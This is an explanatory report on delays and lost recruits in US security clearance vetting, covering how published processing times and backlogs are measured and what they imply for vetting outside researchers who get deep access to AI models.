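# Delays and Lost Recruits from Security Vetting of Technical Researchers

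## What security vetting is and which researchers face it

Security vetting is the process of deciding whether to trust a person with sensitive information, systems or places. Governments do it before they let anyone read classified documents, and the companies that build advanced AI models have reasons to do something similar before they let outsiders study a model's inner workings. A government case can take months, and in many posts the candidate cannot start until it ends. Employers filling ordinary jobs can usually find someone else who will wait, but this is often impossible when a job requires a rare technical skill, because the few people who have it have other offers.

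In September 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which was rebuilding its workforce after cuts the year before, had roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*). Some of them may not mind the wait. But the Performance Accountability Council, which oversees US vetting reform, wrote in its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) that many otherwise qualified candidates had given up on government work instead of going through vetting, though it didn't give a number.

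### One applicant, from offer to clearance

Carla Benning, a hypothetical applicant, is a US citizen finishing a doctorate in machine learning. She spent one year of it at a university in Switzerland. A Defense Department laboratory wants to hire her for a job that requires a Top Secret clearance.

A security clearance is a government's formal decision that a person may see classified information up to a stated level. The United States has three levels, based on the harm that officials could reasonably expect from a disclosure: damage to national security for Confidential, serious damage for Secret, and exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret. Sensitive Compartmented Information is a separate designation that gives people who already hold Top Secret access to particular compartments of intelligence. Newer official statistics sort investigations by tier. Benning's would fall in the high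 tier, and Confidential and Secret cases fall in the moderate tier.

*The Personnel Vetting Process* (Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues), a guide that the research organisation RAND produced for the US government, divides vetting into as many as six steps. The first is a job offer. Candidates cannot apply for a clearance on their own. An agency has to sponsor them for a specific position that needs classified access, and it normally makes them a conditional offer of employment first. Candidates who drop out after this point are therefore people the agency had already chosen, which matters when counting lost recruits.

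Benning next fills in an electronic questionnaire, Standard Form 86, with her past addresses, jobs, education and foreign contacts. Her year in Switzerland makes the form longer. She also gives fingerprints, which the government must receive and process before the investigation can begin. Her sponsor checks the form and may send it back for correction, and the investigating agency can also reject the package later. The Performance Accountability Council reported a rejection rate of 2.9 percent in the third quarter of fiscal year 2026, with an average of 12.5 days to resolve each rejected case. Agencies had only begun to use a simpler replacement form that spring.

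The sponsoring agency then runs initial database checks covering credit, identity, citizenship, and federal financial and law-enforcement records. If these find no problems, it may make a preliminary determination, such as an interim clearance, that lets Benning start work before vetting is complete. The agency can withdraw this permission at any time, and some agencies never give it. A candidate who does not get it may still receive a full clearance later. This step probably matters most to Benning because she cares about when she can start work and draw a salary, and the final decision may come long afterwards.

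The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), the main federal investigator, describes its background investigations in *Investigations & Clearance Process*. DCSA may search the records of police forces, courts, employers, universities and creditors. Its investigators may contact Benning's friends, relatives, landlords, neighbours and co-workers to confirm where she lived and worked and to ask about her character. Several investigators can work on the case at once, depending on where she has lived, and one of them may interview her to clear up gaps in the form. They write a report and pass it on, but don't decide the case themselves.

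Adjudication is the stage in which an official weighs the findings and decides whether to grant the clearance. The adjudicator applies 13 published guidelines, which Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues list in *Frequently Asked Questions and Common Misperceptions*. They include allegiance, foreign influence, debt, drugs, criminal conduct and the use of information technology. The adjudicator would consider Benning's friends in Zurich under foreign influence. The adjudicator weighs both favorable and unfavorable information about the whole person, and can set a concern aside because it is old, minor or unlikely to recur. If Benning is denied a clearance, she can appeal to a board or to the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals, as DCSA's *Adjudications* explains. If she is granted one, she is eligible for access, but she must also need the particular information for her work and sign a nondisclosure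 agreement before she can see it.

After that she enters continuous vetting, in which automated systems check cleared people against records of crime, credit, foreign travel, terrorism and suspicious financial activity, among other things. This replaced the full reinvestigations every five to ten years, which DCSA ended, with a few exceptions, at the end of June 2026. Under DCSA's *Changes to the Five-Year Update Criteria* (2026), people who hold clearances through private contractors must still submit an updated questionnaire every five years, at every clearance level.

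If Benning had applied to an intelligence agency, she might also have faced a polygraph and a medical or psychological examination. Most other agencies do not require these. According to the U.S. Intelligence Community's *Security Clearance Process*, candidates should expect to wait 9 to 12 months on average, and already holding a clearance may not shorten the wait.

### Who does what

DCSA performs about 95 percent of the federal government's background investigations, according to *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), a report from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. About two dozen other agencies also investigate, including several intelligence agencies that vet their own staff. Most agencies adjudicate their own employees' cases, while DCSA adjudicates those of defence civilians, service members and defence contractors' staff. Delays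 in DCSA's investigations therefore affect nearly every federal employer at once, whereas a slow adjudication office mostly affects its own agency.

The Director of National Intelligence sets the rules for national security positions and collects timing data from the agencies. The Office of Personnel Management, the government's central personnel office, sets the rules for "suitability", a separate judgement about whether someone's character and conduct fit federal employment. Benning needs a favourable decision on both security and suitability, though her agency will often make the two together. The Performance Accountability Council brings these bodies together with the White House budget office and the defence department, and is accountable to the president for reform. More than 100 departments and agencies have some part in the clearance process.

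### Why technical researchers are hard to replace

Some technical specialisms are small. By a rough count, only hundreds of people worldwide worked full time on technical AI safety in 2025, and an employer with a specific problem, such as detecting deception from a model's internal activity, can use only a fraction of them. Training programmes produce many more newcomers than they used to, but a newcomer cannot readily replace someone who has already built the tools.

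These people can also find work elsewhere. In 2025 the leading AI companies competed for researchers with large cash bonuses and payments to cover the shares that recruits would forfeit by leaving their employers, according to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*. *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay* cites a Wired report, which a Meta spokesperson called false, of packages worth as much as $300 million over four years. Even if the report was right, only a handful of people received sums like that, so they are a poor guide to what Benning could earn. But a private employer can often give her a start date now, while the laboratory has to wait until somebody else has finished checking her.

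Vetting delays matter more when the work is short. A six-month wait adds 5 percent to the length of a ten-year career, but much outside research on AI models is far shorter. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators had one week with each of two Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, before release. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. A three-month check would take about three times as long as a 20-day evaluation, and the developer would probably release the model before the check finished.

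Non-citizens do not qualify for a US security clearance, a rule that ClearanceJobs' *Security clearances for non-U.S. citizens* traces to Executive Order 12968. The most they can hold is a Limited Access Authorization, which DCSA's *Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities* describes as access to one named programme or project, at Secret level or below, that lapses when the work ends. Non-citizens can get this authorisation only if they have a unique or unusual skill that is urgently needed for a specific defence requirement and no cleared or clearable citizen is available, according to a Defense Department security checklist reproduced by STIG Viewer (2026). The checklist also rules out interim access while the application is pending. Although the authorisation stops at Secret, applicants go through the type of investigation that the government uses for Top Secret.

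The citizenship requirement for clearances excludes a large share of the people who train in the field. Of the 2,595 people who earned US research doctorates in computer and information science in 2024, 57.7 percent held temporary visas, 37.1 percent were citizens or permanent residents, and the rest had unknown status, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Computer and information science research doctorate recipients*. The citizens and permanent residents together numbered about 960, and the permanent residents among them cannot hold a clearance either.

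The data on established researchers are similar but harder to interpret. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, re-examined a sample of 675 authors with papers at NeurIPS 2019, a leading AI conference. Of those who then worked at US institutions, 31 percent had taken their first degree in the United States and 27 percent in China. Where someone took their first degree roughly indicates their origin but is a poor guide to their current citizenship. Of the 100 Chinese-origin researchers at US institutions in 2019, 87 were still at US institutions six years later, and some may have become citizens since. Naturalised citizens can hold clearances, but many will have parents or siblings abroad, which gives an investigator more to check under the foreign influence guideline.

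Some researchers face vetting even though they never apply for a clearance. The Pentagon checks for ties to China among professors whose research it funds. *After watchdog slams understaffing, AI to vet Pentagon-backed professors’ China ties* (Sternstein, 2026) reported that the Pentagon was turning to AI for these checks after a watchdog criticised the shortage of staff. It also reported that experts feared real espionage could go undetected unless humans made the final judgement.

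### Deep model access and the case for vetting it

Safety researchers often need deep model access, which goes beyond typing requests into the public product and reading the answers. It means access to a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), its internal activity as it runs, models the developer has not yet released, or versions with fewer safeguards. An "outside researcher" here is anyone who studies a developer's model without working for that developer.

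Charnock and colleagues sort access by how far into the model a researcher can see, and the risks rise as the view gets deeper.

| Access | What the researcher can do | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send requests and read outputs, sometimes from an unreleased model or a "helpful-only" version without training to refuse harmful requests | Misuse of a model that will assist with an attack |
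| Grey-box | See some internals, such as the probability the model gives each possible next word; retrain the model on chosen data | Exposure of the model's size and design; leaks of methods for defeating its safeguards |
| White-box | See and change all internal activity; retrain the model with custom objectives | Reconstruction of parts of the model, potentially even its weights |

Deep access, as defined above, does not correspond to a particular level on this ladder. Access to a helpful-only model counts as black-box because the researcher sees only its outputs, but a malicious user could do a lot of harm with the model without seeing its internals.

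Theft of model weights most resembles theft of a state secret, because anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's controls. The US government shares this concern. *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that a presidential memo of June 2026 directed agencies to guard frontier models and their data centres from foreign adversaries. Leaks can also be unintentional. An evaluator who works for several developers can carry know-how from one to another without noticing.

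Vetting researchers is only one way to reduce these risks, and Charnock and colleagues, who think evaluators are unlikely to leak, give more space to other measures. A developer can keep the weights on its own servers and let researchers work through a controlled interface. It can also log what they do, close their accounts automatically when the project ends, and bind them with nondisclosure agreements. Charnock and colleagues discuss personnel screening mainly as a safeguard for work on a developer's premises. A controlled interface makes weights much harder for anyone to steal, but it does less to stop a researcher who has permission to query a helpful-only model and intends to misuse the answers. For that risk, the developer has to rely more on vetting.

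A check of that kind differs from a clearance in ways that limit what federal evidence can show. The state decides whether to grant a clearance under published guidelines, with a route of appeal, and the clearance goes with a job. Model access is usually a private company's decision about one project. The company can choose its own checks, accept non-citizens and approve a researcher within days. It also generally lacks the government's access to law-enforcement records, and a researcher it turns down may have nowhere to appeal. Federal processing times therefore do not predict how long a developer would take, but they are worth studying because they form the longest record available. Congress set the traditional measure of investigation speed in 2004, and officials have argued in public about delays ever since.

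The closest federal equivalent to a model-access decision may be the Limited Access Authorization rather than the ordinary clearance. Like a model-access decision, it covers a single project, exists for people with unusual skills, and ends when the project does.

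## How to read a published processing time

Official figures for how long the US government took to investigate or fully process Top Secret and other high-risk cases in 2026 range from 57 to 243 days. The figures differ because they cover different people and different parts of the process, and because officials excluded different cases before averaging. Carla Benning, the hypothetical applicant to a defence laboratory, would need to know how officials calculated a figure before she could use it to plan her year.

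The Performance Accountability Council publishes quarterly average processing times for the government as a whole and for DCSA's investigations. DCSA presents separate averages for contractors' staff to an advisory committee of officials and company representatives. ClearanceJobs, a careers site for people with clearances, reports those averages. The table gives the main figures for fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025.

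| Whose cases | Stages | Cases averaged | Period | Days, high risk or Top Secret | Days, moderate risk or Secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone DCSA investigates | Investigation | Fastest 90 percent | April–June 2026 | 67 (60 in a supplement) | 49 (40 in a supplement) |
| Everyone DCSA investigates | Investigation | All | April–June 2026 | 82 | 57 |
| Whole government | End to end | Fastest 90 percent | October–December 2025 | 205 | 92 |
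| Whole government | End to end | Fastest 90 percent | April–June 2026 (projected) | 146 | 82 |
| Contractors' staff | End to end | Fastest 90 percent | October–December 2025 | 227 | 156 |
| Contractors' staff | End to end | All | Presented September 2026 | 243 | 197 |

The 60-day figure comes from the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics*, a set of charts that accompanies the main report. The main report gives 67 days for the same quarter, and the council did not explain the difference. The previous quarter's supplement also gave 60, so somebody may have carried the old number over. The main report's 67 is safer to use.

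### People and stages

An investigation average leaves out adjudication and initiation, the stage when the sponsor checks the applicant's form and sends it on. For contractors, these two stages together now take longer than the investigation. ClearanceJobs reported the breakdown that Tom Giancoli of DCSA gave the advisory committee. *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* (Jamison, 2026) dates the meeting to 2 September. A Top Secret case averaged 20 days in initiation, 97 in investigation and 126 in adjudication, a total of 243. A Secret case averaged 21, 59 and 117, a total of 197. An employer who looked only at the investigation average would have expected a Secret clearance in about two months, but the average case took about six and a half.

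The split between stages was different for the government as a whole. According to the Performance Accountability Council, high-risk cases in July to September 2025 took an average of 220 days (12 for initiation, 168 for investigation and 40 for adjudication). Moderate-risk cases took 109 days (4, 68 and 37). Faster investigations could greatly shorten the wait for the average applicant in those figures, but would help much less for a contractor's employee who waits four months for an adjudicator.

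The fairest comparison of contractors' times with government-wide times uses October to December 2025, because officials averaged the fastest 90 percent of cases for both. ClearanceJobs reported averages of 227 days for contractors' Top Secret cases and 156 for their Secret cases. The government-wide averages, which also cover civil servants and service members, were 205 and 92 days, so contractors' Secret cases took 64 days longer on average.

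Benning would be a defence civilian, so neither set of figures fits her exactly. The government-wide average combines defence civilians with everyone else. The contractor average excludes her, although DCSA would adjudicate her case as it does contractors' cases. The risk tiers make the comparison even less exact because they also include public trust posts whose holders never see classified information, as Jones points out in *DCSA Processing Times*, a guide on a job board's blog.

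These averages leave out some delays. According to Jamison, a contractors' representative told the September meeting that unresolved continuous vetting alerts had stopped some employees from moving to new positions or programmes. Those employees already had clearances, so their waits do not count as processing time for a new case.

### The slowest tenth

Officials calculate a "fastest 90 percent" average by setting aside the slowest tenth of the cases they finished in a quarter and averaging the rest. The Performance Accountability Council traces this convention to Congress in 2004. That year's law also set a 60-day standard, which many employers still remember, but Congress repealed the standard in December 2023 and did not replace it with another fixed number of days, according to Jones.

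An agency manager who wants to know whether ordinary work is speeding up may reasonably leave out the slowest cases, because a few that drag on for years can pull the average far above what most applicants experience. But an applicant's own case may be one of the slow ones, and the average doesn't show how long those cases take.

Readers can calculate the average for the slowest tenth of DCSA's investigations in the first two quarters of 2026, because the Performance Accountability Council published averages both with and without them. From April to June, high-risk investigations averaged 82 days across all cases and 67 days across the fastest 90 percent, so the remaining tenth must have averaged 10 × 82 − 9 × 67 = 217 days. The same calculation gives 129 days for moderate-risk investigations. The council rounds to whole days, so either result could be off by about ten days. Even so, the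 slowest tenth of high-risk applicants waited an average of roughly seven months for the investigation alone, more than three times the 67-day average for the rest.

The council does not say who these people are. Benning is probably more likely than most applicants to be among them, because her year in Switzerland gives investigators more to check. The same would be true of many researchers who have studied abroad or have family overseas. If so, the convention tends to leave out the cases that matter most to an employer of technical researchers.

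The government has begun to report average processing times for all cases instead of only the fastest 90 percent. According to GAO, guidance from November 2023 set goals for the all-case average, to take effect in fiscal 2026. The Performance Accountability Council switched to that average for DCSA's investigations in its report on April to June 2026, and warned that the switch would make reported times look slower. The report's government-wide end-to-end averages still used the fastest 90 percent.

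Figures from before and after the change to counting every case need to be compared carefully. The council gave both averages for two quarters, and between those quarters high-risk investigations became faster by either measure, falling from 90 days to 67 under the old convention and from 108 to 82 with every case included. The contractor figures have no such overlap. Contractors' Top Secret average was between 239 and 249 days in ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Process a Security Clearance* (2025) and 227 days at the end of that year. DCSA then switched to counting all cases and reported 243. ClearanceJobs described contractors' waits as still rising, but cautioned that the new figures could not be compared directly with the old ones.

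A rough comparison suggests that the Top Secret increase may not be real. Including the slowest tenth of cases added 15 days to the average high-risk investigation, and contractors' Top Secret average rose by 16. Their Secret average rose by 41 days, whereas including the slowest tenth added only 8 to the average moderate-risk investigation. Slow initiations and adjudications would add to those 8 days, but perhaps not enough to account for all 41. The advisory committee's record gives other evidence that adjudication had slowed, since an industry member had already raised lengthening adjudication times in March (NISPPAC, 2026).

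Even an average of "all cases" covers only completed cases. The Performance Accountability Council noted in its report on late 2025 that the completion of old cases was raising the mean. An agency that clears its oldest cases can therefore report longer times while the wait for new applicants is getting shorter. Candidates who withdraw have no decision date, so they are presumably left out of the average.

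### The 2025 audit

In December 2025 GAO published an audit of the data that agencies send to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). The auditors examined 305 statistics for April to June 2024 from seven selected agencies, including DCSA, the Treasury and the Department of Energy. They recalculated most of these from the agencies' records of individual cases and compared the results with the numbers ODNI was using. They found that 118 of the 305 statistics were inaccurate and another 73 were incomplete.

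Of the 42 statistics that measured processing time, 36 (86 percent) were inaccurate, by 1 to 63 percent. GAO states that the results do not generalise beyond the seven agencies, which it chose for variety rather than at random. A single mistake in DCSA's method caused 30 of the 36 errors. Of the 12 statistics that mistake did not affect, six were inaccurate, all by less than 20 percent.

The mistake still mattered because it affected the timing data for 95 percent of the clearances the government completed. In its audit, GAO could test whether an average followed from the case records but not whether the dates in those records were right, so the true picture would, if anything, be worse.

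### DCSA's averaging error in ten invented cases

ODNI's guidance tells agencies to remove the slowest tenth of cases once, ranked by end-to-end time, and calculate every average from the remaining cases. DCSA instead removed the slowest tenth separately for each stage. The ten invented cases below show the effect.

| Case | Initiation | Investigation | Adjudication | End to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
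| A | 5 | 40 | 10 | 55 |
| B | 5 | 45 | 15 | 65 |
| C | 10 | 50 | 10 | 70 |
| D | 10 | 50 | 20 | 80 |
| E | 10 | 55 | 20 | 85 |
| F | 10 | 60 | 20 | 90 |
| G | 60 | 50 | 20 | 130 |
| H | 10 | 60 | 95 | 165 |
| I | 15 | 175 | 15 | 205 |
| J | 33 | 130 | 50 | 213 |
| Average by ODNI's method | 15 | 65 | 25 | 105 |
| Average by DCSA's method | 12 | 60 | 20 | 105 |

ODNI's method drops case J, which took the longest overall, and calculates all four averages from cases A to I. DCSA instead started from all ten cases for each average and dropped the slowest by that measure: J for end-to-end time, G for initiation, I for investigation and H for adjudication. The four averages therefore came from four different sets of cases, even though they appeared side by side.

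This error can make a stage look faster, but never slower, because removing the largest number from each column gives the lowest average that any nine of the ten cases could produce. The end-to-end average does not change.

A reader can check for this error by adding up the stages. When all the averages come from the same cases, the stages add up to the end-to-end figure, apart from rounding. In the example, ODNI's method gives 15 + 65 + 25 = 105, while the stages in DCSA's version add up to only 92. The 2025 and 2026 breakdowns quoted above add up, which suggests that officials used one set of cases for each, though the figures could still be wrong.

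One of GAO's real examples is the General Services Administration, which manages federal buildings and purchasing. ODNI put the agency's average initiation time at 28 days when it was 36, and its average adjudication time at 8 days when it was 14. In another case, the error led ODNI to conclude wrongly that the Defense Department had met a timeliness goal for contractors.

DCSA officials agreed with the finding and told GAO that they had used the wrong method since fiscal year 2020 and corrected it starting in October 2024. Stage averages from those years are too low, so comparing them with later averages would overstate any increase. GAO has separately reported that average times for a first Top Secret clearance increased from fiscal year 2022 to 2025.

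The 2025 and 2026 figures date from after the correction, but they could still contain other errors. GAO found that ODNI had no proper process for testing the data it received, and ODNI replied that it lacked the infrastructure and expertise for audits. The Performance Accountability Council has since written that ODNI will act on GAO's recommendations.

### When the clock starts and stops

Benning would probably start counting on the day she got her offer. At the time of GAO's audit, ODNI started counting when the applicant submitted the questionnaire. This left out the time she would spend filling it in, which officials at most of the audited agencies estimated at 3 to 10 days. It also left out 2 to 5 days if her agency sent the form back for correction. Together these add up to as many as 15 unmeasured days, though many applicants would have fewer. Officials reported finding errors in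 5 percent of applications at DCSA and 50 percent at the US Agency for International Development.

However, adding 15 days to a 2026 figure could be a mistake. ODNI told GAO that a new measure covering the missing time would take effect in fiscal 2026. The Performance Accountability Council already describes end-to-end time as starting when the agency begins to collect information from the applicant, which should include filling in the form. Jones noticed that this conflicts with the definition ODNI gave GAO, and found no source showing which definition the 2026 figures use.

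A published processing time ends when somebody records the decision in a government database. That may be long after the person has started work, since many people start on a preliminary determination. For high-risk cases, this determination took 24 days on average in April to June 2026. Someone whose agency does not allow an early start may still have to wait for a start date after the decision.

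### Figures that change after publication

Jones also found that the Performance Accountability Council had revised a figure without saying so. The council's first report on October to December 2025 gave the government-wide average for a Secret clearance as 104 days, according to Jones, and its next report gave 92 days for the same quarter. The supplement issued with that second report and the main report after it also give 92, so 92 is the number to use.

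Late data may explain the change. The Performance Accountability Council noted in the earlier report that officials collect end-to-end data by hand and that the data run a quarter behind, so 104 may have been provisional. But the Top Secret average was 205 in both reports, which is a little odd if the earlier figures were incomplete.

A larger revision involves Top Secret investigations. In its report on January to March 2026, the Performance Accountability Council announced an average of 57 days under a heading about the fastest investigations in over a decade. In its next report, the Council gave the same quarter's average for high-risk cases as 90 days, still counting only the fastest 90 percent, and did not explain the change. The first report said the 57-day speed was reached "by the end of the quarter", so that figure may have covered only the last few weeks.

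The choice between the two numbers reverses the trend. The next quarter's 67 days looks like a slowdown compared with 57, but it is an improvement of about a quarter compared with 90. For tracking these figures over time, taking the whole series from the latest report is more reliable than adding each new number to an old spreadsheet.

### Questions to ask of any processing time

- Whose cases does it cover? Benning needs a figure for defence civilians seeking Top Secret clearances. Jones advises employers to ask their own security officer how long the last five submissions took. Five cases are very few, but they may resemble the next one more closely than a national average does.
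- When does the count begin? It could be the job offer, the day the applicant receives the form, or the day she submits it.
- When does it end? The end of the investigation, the recorded decision and the first day at work can be months apart.
- Which cases are missing? Besides the slowest tenth, these may include cases still open and candidates who gave up. If the people facing the longest waits are the likeliest to leave, the average for those who stay will understate the wait that drove the others away.
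- Is it an average or a percentile? The average of the fastest 90 percent is easy to confuse with the time in which 90 percent of cases finish. In the ten invented cases the average is 105 days, but it takes 205 days for nine of the ten to finish.

The percentile is usually more useful to someone deciding whether to turn down another offer, because it shows how long she should be prepared to wait. DCSA has set this kind of target for its checks on companies, aiming to finish 90 percent of cases within 14 days and the rest within 30. The 30-day target matters because the 14-day target alone would set no limit for the slowest tenth of cases.

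## How backlogs form and how they were cut

The backlog, which official reports also call the inventory, is the number of investigations open at a given time. The National Background Investigations Bureau, which did most federal investigations before DCSA took over the work in 2019, considered about 180,000 open cases healthy. That was roughly six weeks of work, and the bureau expected to meet its timeliness targets at that level. By February 2018 it had almost four times as many open cases, according to GAO.

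The backlog peaked at 725,000 two months later. DCSA's acting director, Overbaugh (2026), gave that figure in testimony to Congress in *An Update on DoD's Struggling Background Check System*.

| Date | Open investigations | Source |
|---|---|---|
| August 2014 | 190,700 | GAO |
| April 2017 | 581,200 | GAO |
| September 2017 | 709,100 | GAO |
| February 2018 | 710,800 | GAO |
| April 2018 | 725,000 | Overbaugh |
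| February 2019 | 565,000 | GAO |
| September 2024 | 291,200 | DCSA |
| April 2025 | 222,700 | DCSA |
| December 2025 | 117,000 | Performance Accountability Council |
| January 2026 | 98,000 | Performance Accountability Council |
| April–June 2026 | Over 152,000 | Performance Accountability Council |

### What the totals include

The National Background Investigations Bureau's *Report on Backlog of Personnel Security Clearance Investigations* (2018) lists about 314,000 first investigations for clearances pending on 2 July 2018, including about 98,000 for Top Secret, and another 218,000 reinvestigations. The number of people waiting for a first clearance was therefore less than half of the total backlog at its April peak. Headlines that year about 700,000 people waiting for clearances were wrong, because the total included periodic rechecks of people who already had clearances and suitability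 checks on people who would never see classified information.

Since early 2022, the Performance Accountability Council has counted only initial cases in the backlog. The case types it excludes have averaged 10 percent of the total. Including them would raise the January 2026 figure from 98,000 to about 109,000, so the change in definition explains very little of the fall from 725,000.

It does affect the more recent comparison. DCSA's figure of 291,200 for September 2024 probably includes every type of case. *What DCSA Actually Does*, a guide on a job board's blog, gives roughly 259,000 for the same quarter, and the difference roughly matches the number of cases in the excluded types. If DCSA's figure does include every type, the backlog fell by about 62 percent between then and January 2026, rather than the 66 percent that the table implies.

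### The contractor the government dropped

In August 2014 hackers attacked US Investigations Services (USIS), the private company that did many of the government's background checks, and compromised the files of 25,000 Homeland Security workers. The next month the Office of Personnel Management decided not to renew the company's contracts, as New Hampshire Public Radio (2014) reported. USIS had been handling about 21,000 investigations a month, according to Nextgov's *OPM terminating USIS background-check contract* (2014).

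The government had other reasons to distrust USIS. The Justice Department alleged that the company gave the government incomplete reviews of about 665,000 investigations between 2008 and 2012, according to *Review of Questionable Background Investigations* (2018) by TIGTA, the federal tax service's inspector general. Dropping USIS may well have been right on security grounds, but nobody was ready to take over its work. The National Background Investigations Bureau later put the loss at 60 percent of investigative capacity, though it did not explain how it measured capacity.

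Stricter investigation standards began to take effect the following month, so the remaining investigators had more work to do on each case. The bureau noticed the largest effects when the standards reached Secret cases in October 2015 and Top Secret cases in October 2016. Officials told GAO that other causes included a government shutdown, the 2015 theft of data from the Office of Personnel Management, and a security review that temporarily took the online application form offline.

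Replacing the lost investigators was slow. The Office of Personnel Management announced four new investigation contracts in September 2016, two years after it dropped USIS, and two of them went to companies it already used (OPM, 2016). The bureau had 5,843 investigators that October and over 8,400 by the summer of 2018. According to Federal News Network, it planned to employ no more than 1,975 of its own because it could not absorb more. Experienced investigators had to take time from their own cases to train the new ones, and many investigators were leaving, according to a GAO passage reproduced in the forum post *The Security Clearance Applicant Loses in the DSS vs. NBIB Debate*.

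Between August 2014 and September 2017 the backlog grew by an average of 14,000 cases a month, about two-thirds of what USIS had been handling. The loss of USIS was therefore large enough to explain all of the growth, although the stricter standards probably caused some of it and other investigators must have taken on some of the company's work. The growth was also uneven, with a rise of 135,000 cases between April and July 2017 alone, long after USIS had gone.

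Security Management's *Far Distant Clearings* gave processing times for the first quarter of 2018 of 534 days for Top Secret clearances and 221 days for Secret and Confidential ones. The magazine did not name its source for these figures, which appear to cover defence contractors' staff.

GAO put the clearance process on its High-Risk List of troubled government programmes in January 2018, a year before the list was due for an update. The share of agencies that missed their targets for first Secret clearances in at least three of the year's four quarters had risen from 73 percent in fiscal year 2012 to 98 percent in 2016. Besides delay, GAO's *Government-wide Personnel Security Clearance Process* cites the government's lack of measures for the quality of its investigations and security weaknesses in its computer systems.

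### The arithmetic of a queue

If 50,000 cases are open and an office closes 1,000 a day, a new applicant can expect to wait about 50 days. The general rule is:

average wait in days = open cases ÷ cases closed per day

Queueing theorists call this Little's law. It is exact only when cases arrive about as fast as they leave, but a good approximation when the backlog changes slowly. Analysts should apply it to one type of case at a time, because combining quick checks with year-long investigations gives an average that fits neither.

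The National Background Investigations Bureau published enough data in 2018 to try this. The figures below cover only first investigations, and the second-quarter figures come from the bureau's next quarterly update.

| Type and quarter | Open at end of quarter | Closed per day | Wait by division (days) | Reported average (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret, April–June 2018 | 215,593 | 1,207 | 179 | 179 |
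| Secret, July–September 2018 | 195,908 | 1,283 | 153 | 183 |
| Top Secret, April–June 2018 | 97,987 | 313 | 313 | 390 |
| Top Secret, July–September 2018 | 92,919 | 317 | 294 | 378 |

The two figures match exactly in the first row partly by luck. They differ in the other rows because the reported average covers only finished cases, while dividing open cases by the closing rate estimates the wait for someone who applies now.

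During the summer of 2018, the number of open Secret cases fell by 9 percent and the bureau closed more cases per day. As a result, the expected wait for a new applicant fell from 179 days to 153, but the reported average rose from 179 days to 183.

### How a small loss of staff becomes a long wait

Suppose, using invented numbers, an office has 40,000 open cases and receives and closes 1,000 a day. It then loses a tenth of its investigators.

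| Stage | Closed per day | Open cases | Wait for a new applicant (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the loss | 1,000 | 40,000 | 40 |
| One year after the loss | 900 | 76,500 | 85 |
| Two years after the loss | 900 | 113,000 | 126 |
| All the investigators replaced | 1,000 | 113,000 | 113 |
| After two years at 1,100 a day | 1,100 | 40,000 | 36 |

With a tenth fewer investigators, the office falls behind by another 100 cases every day. After two years the wait has tripled, far more than the increase of about a tenth that might be expected.

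Replacing the lost investigators lets the office keep up with new cases, but it doesn't clear the 73,000 extra cases that built up during the shortage, so the wait would stay at 113 days indefinitely. To get back to 40 days, the office has to employ more investigators than it normally needs. With a tenth more than normal, this takes another two years. The manager must then decide what to do with the extra investigators.

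The US record followed this pattern. The backlog peaked 19 months after the government awarded the replacement contracts. In September 2018, the bureau reported that it did not expect to meet its timeliness standards until mid to late 2020.

A small vetting office is even more vulnerable to staff departures. If an AI company had three people checking outside researchers and one left, it would lose a third of its capacity.

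Hiring more investigators has limits as a remedy because it does not make outside organisations, such as county courts, answer records requests any sooner. According to GAO, the Office of Personnel Management later found that about 95 percent of the time in a highest-tier investigation was spent waiting, either for an outside organisation to supply information or for someone to become free to work on the case.

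### What cut the backlog after 2018

The backlog fell by 160,000 between April 2018 and February 2019. The bureau was still hiring, and had about 8,700 investigators by the end of that period, but its leaders gave much of the credit to a June 2018 memo in which the Director of National Intelligence and the head of the Office of Personnel Management relaxed some requirements. For example, investigators could temporarily interview people by video or telephone in certain circumstances instead of in person.

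The quarterly data support the officials' account. Between April–June and July–September 2018, the number of investigators rose by 4 percent, while the clearance investigations they closed rose by 16 percent. Some recent recruits may have finished their training that summer, which would also raise output. The increase was uneven, however, as the bureau closed 6 percent more first investigations and 41 percent more reinvestigations.

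The clearance backlog shrank by 64,000 cases that quarter, but about 39,000 of those were reinvestigations of people who already had clearances. Less than half of the reduction could therefore have directly helped people waiting to start a job. Applicants also benefited indirectly if investigators then had more time for their cases.

The government largely replaced reinvestigations with continuous vetting. This removed around 200,000 cases from the backlog, roughly a third of the decline between 2018 and January 2026. That estimate assumes that, without the change, the backlog would still include nearly as many reinvestigations as it did in July 2018.

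It is harder to judge whether the lighter checks were also worse. GAO complained that the government had concentrated on the backlog without establishing measures of quality. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence developed a quality measure in 2019, after the June 2018 memo had taken effect, so officials had no government-wide measure from before the change for comparison.

### The second fall, from 2024 to 2026

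By September 2024 the backlog had grown again. Secret investigations took an average of 68 days against a goal of 40, and Top Secret investigations took 169 against a goal of 80, according to Federal News Network's *DCSA 'tiger team' digs into growing background investigations backlog*. The "tiger team" was a group of DCSA staff whose job was to find out why investigations were slow.

The team found that some of the work was unnecessary. The online application system was automatically ordering reinvestigations that continuous vetting had made unnecessary, and changing the software cut reinvestigations by 54 percent. The team also found investigations of people who already had one under way at an equal or higher level, and others that continued after the agency had lost jurisdiction over the person. These findings come from DCSA's own press release, which also lists changes that sped up the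 remaining work, such as reducing duplicate reviews of the same report.

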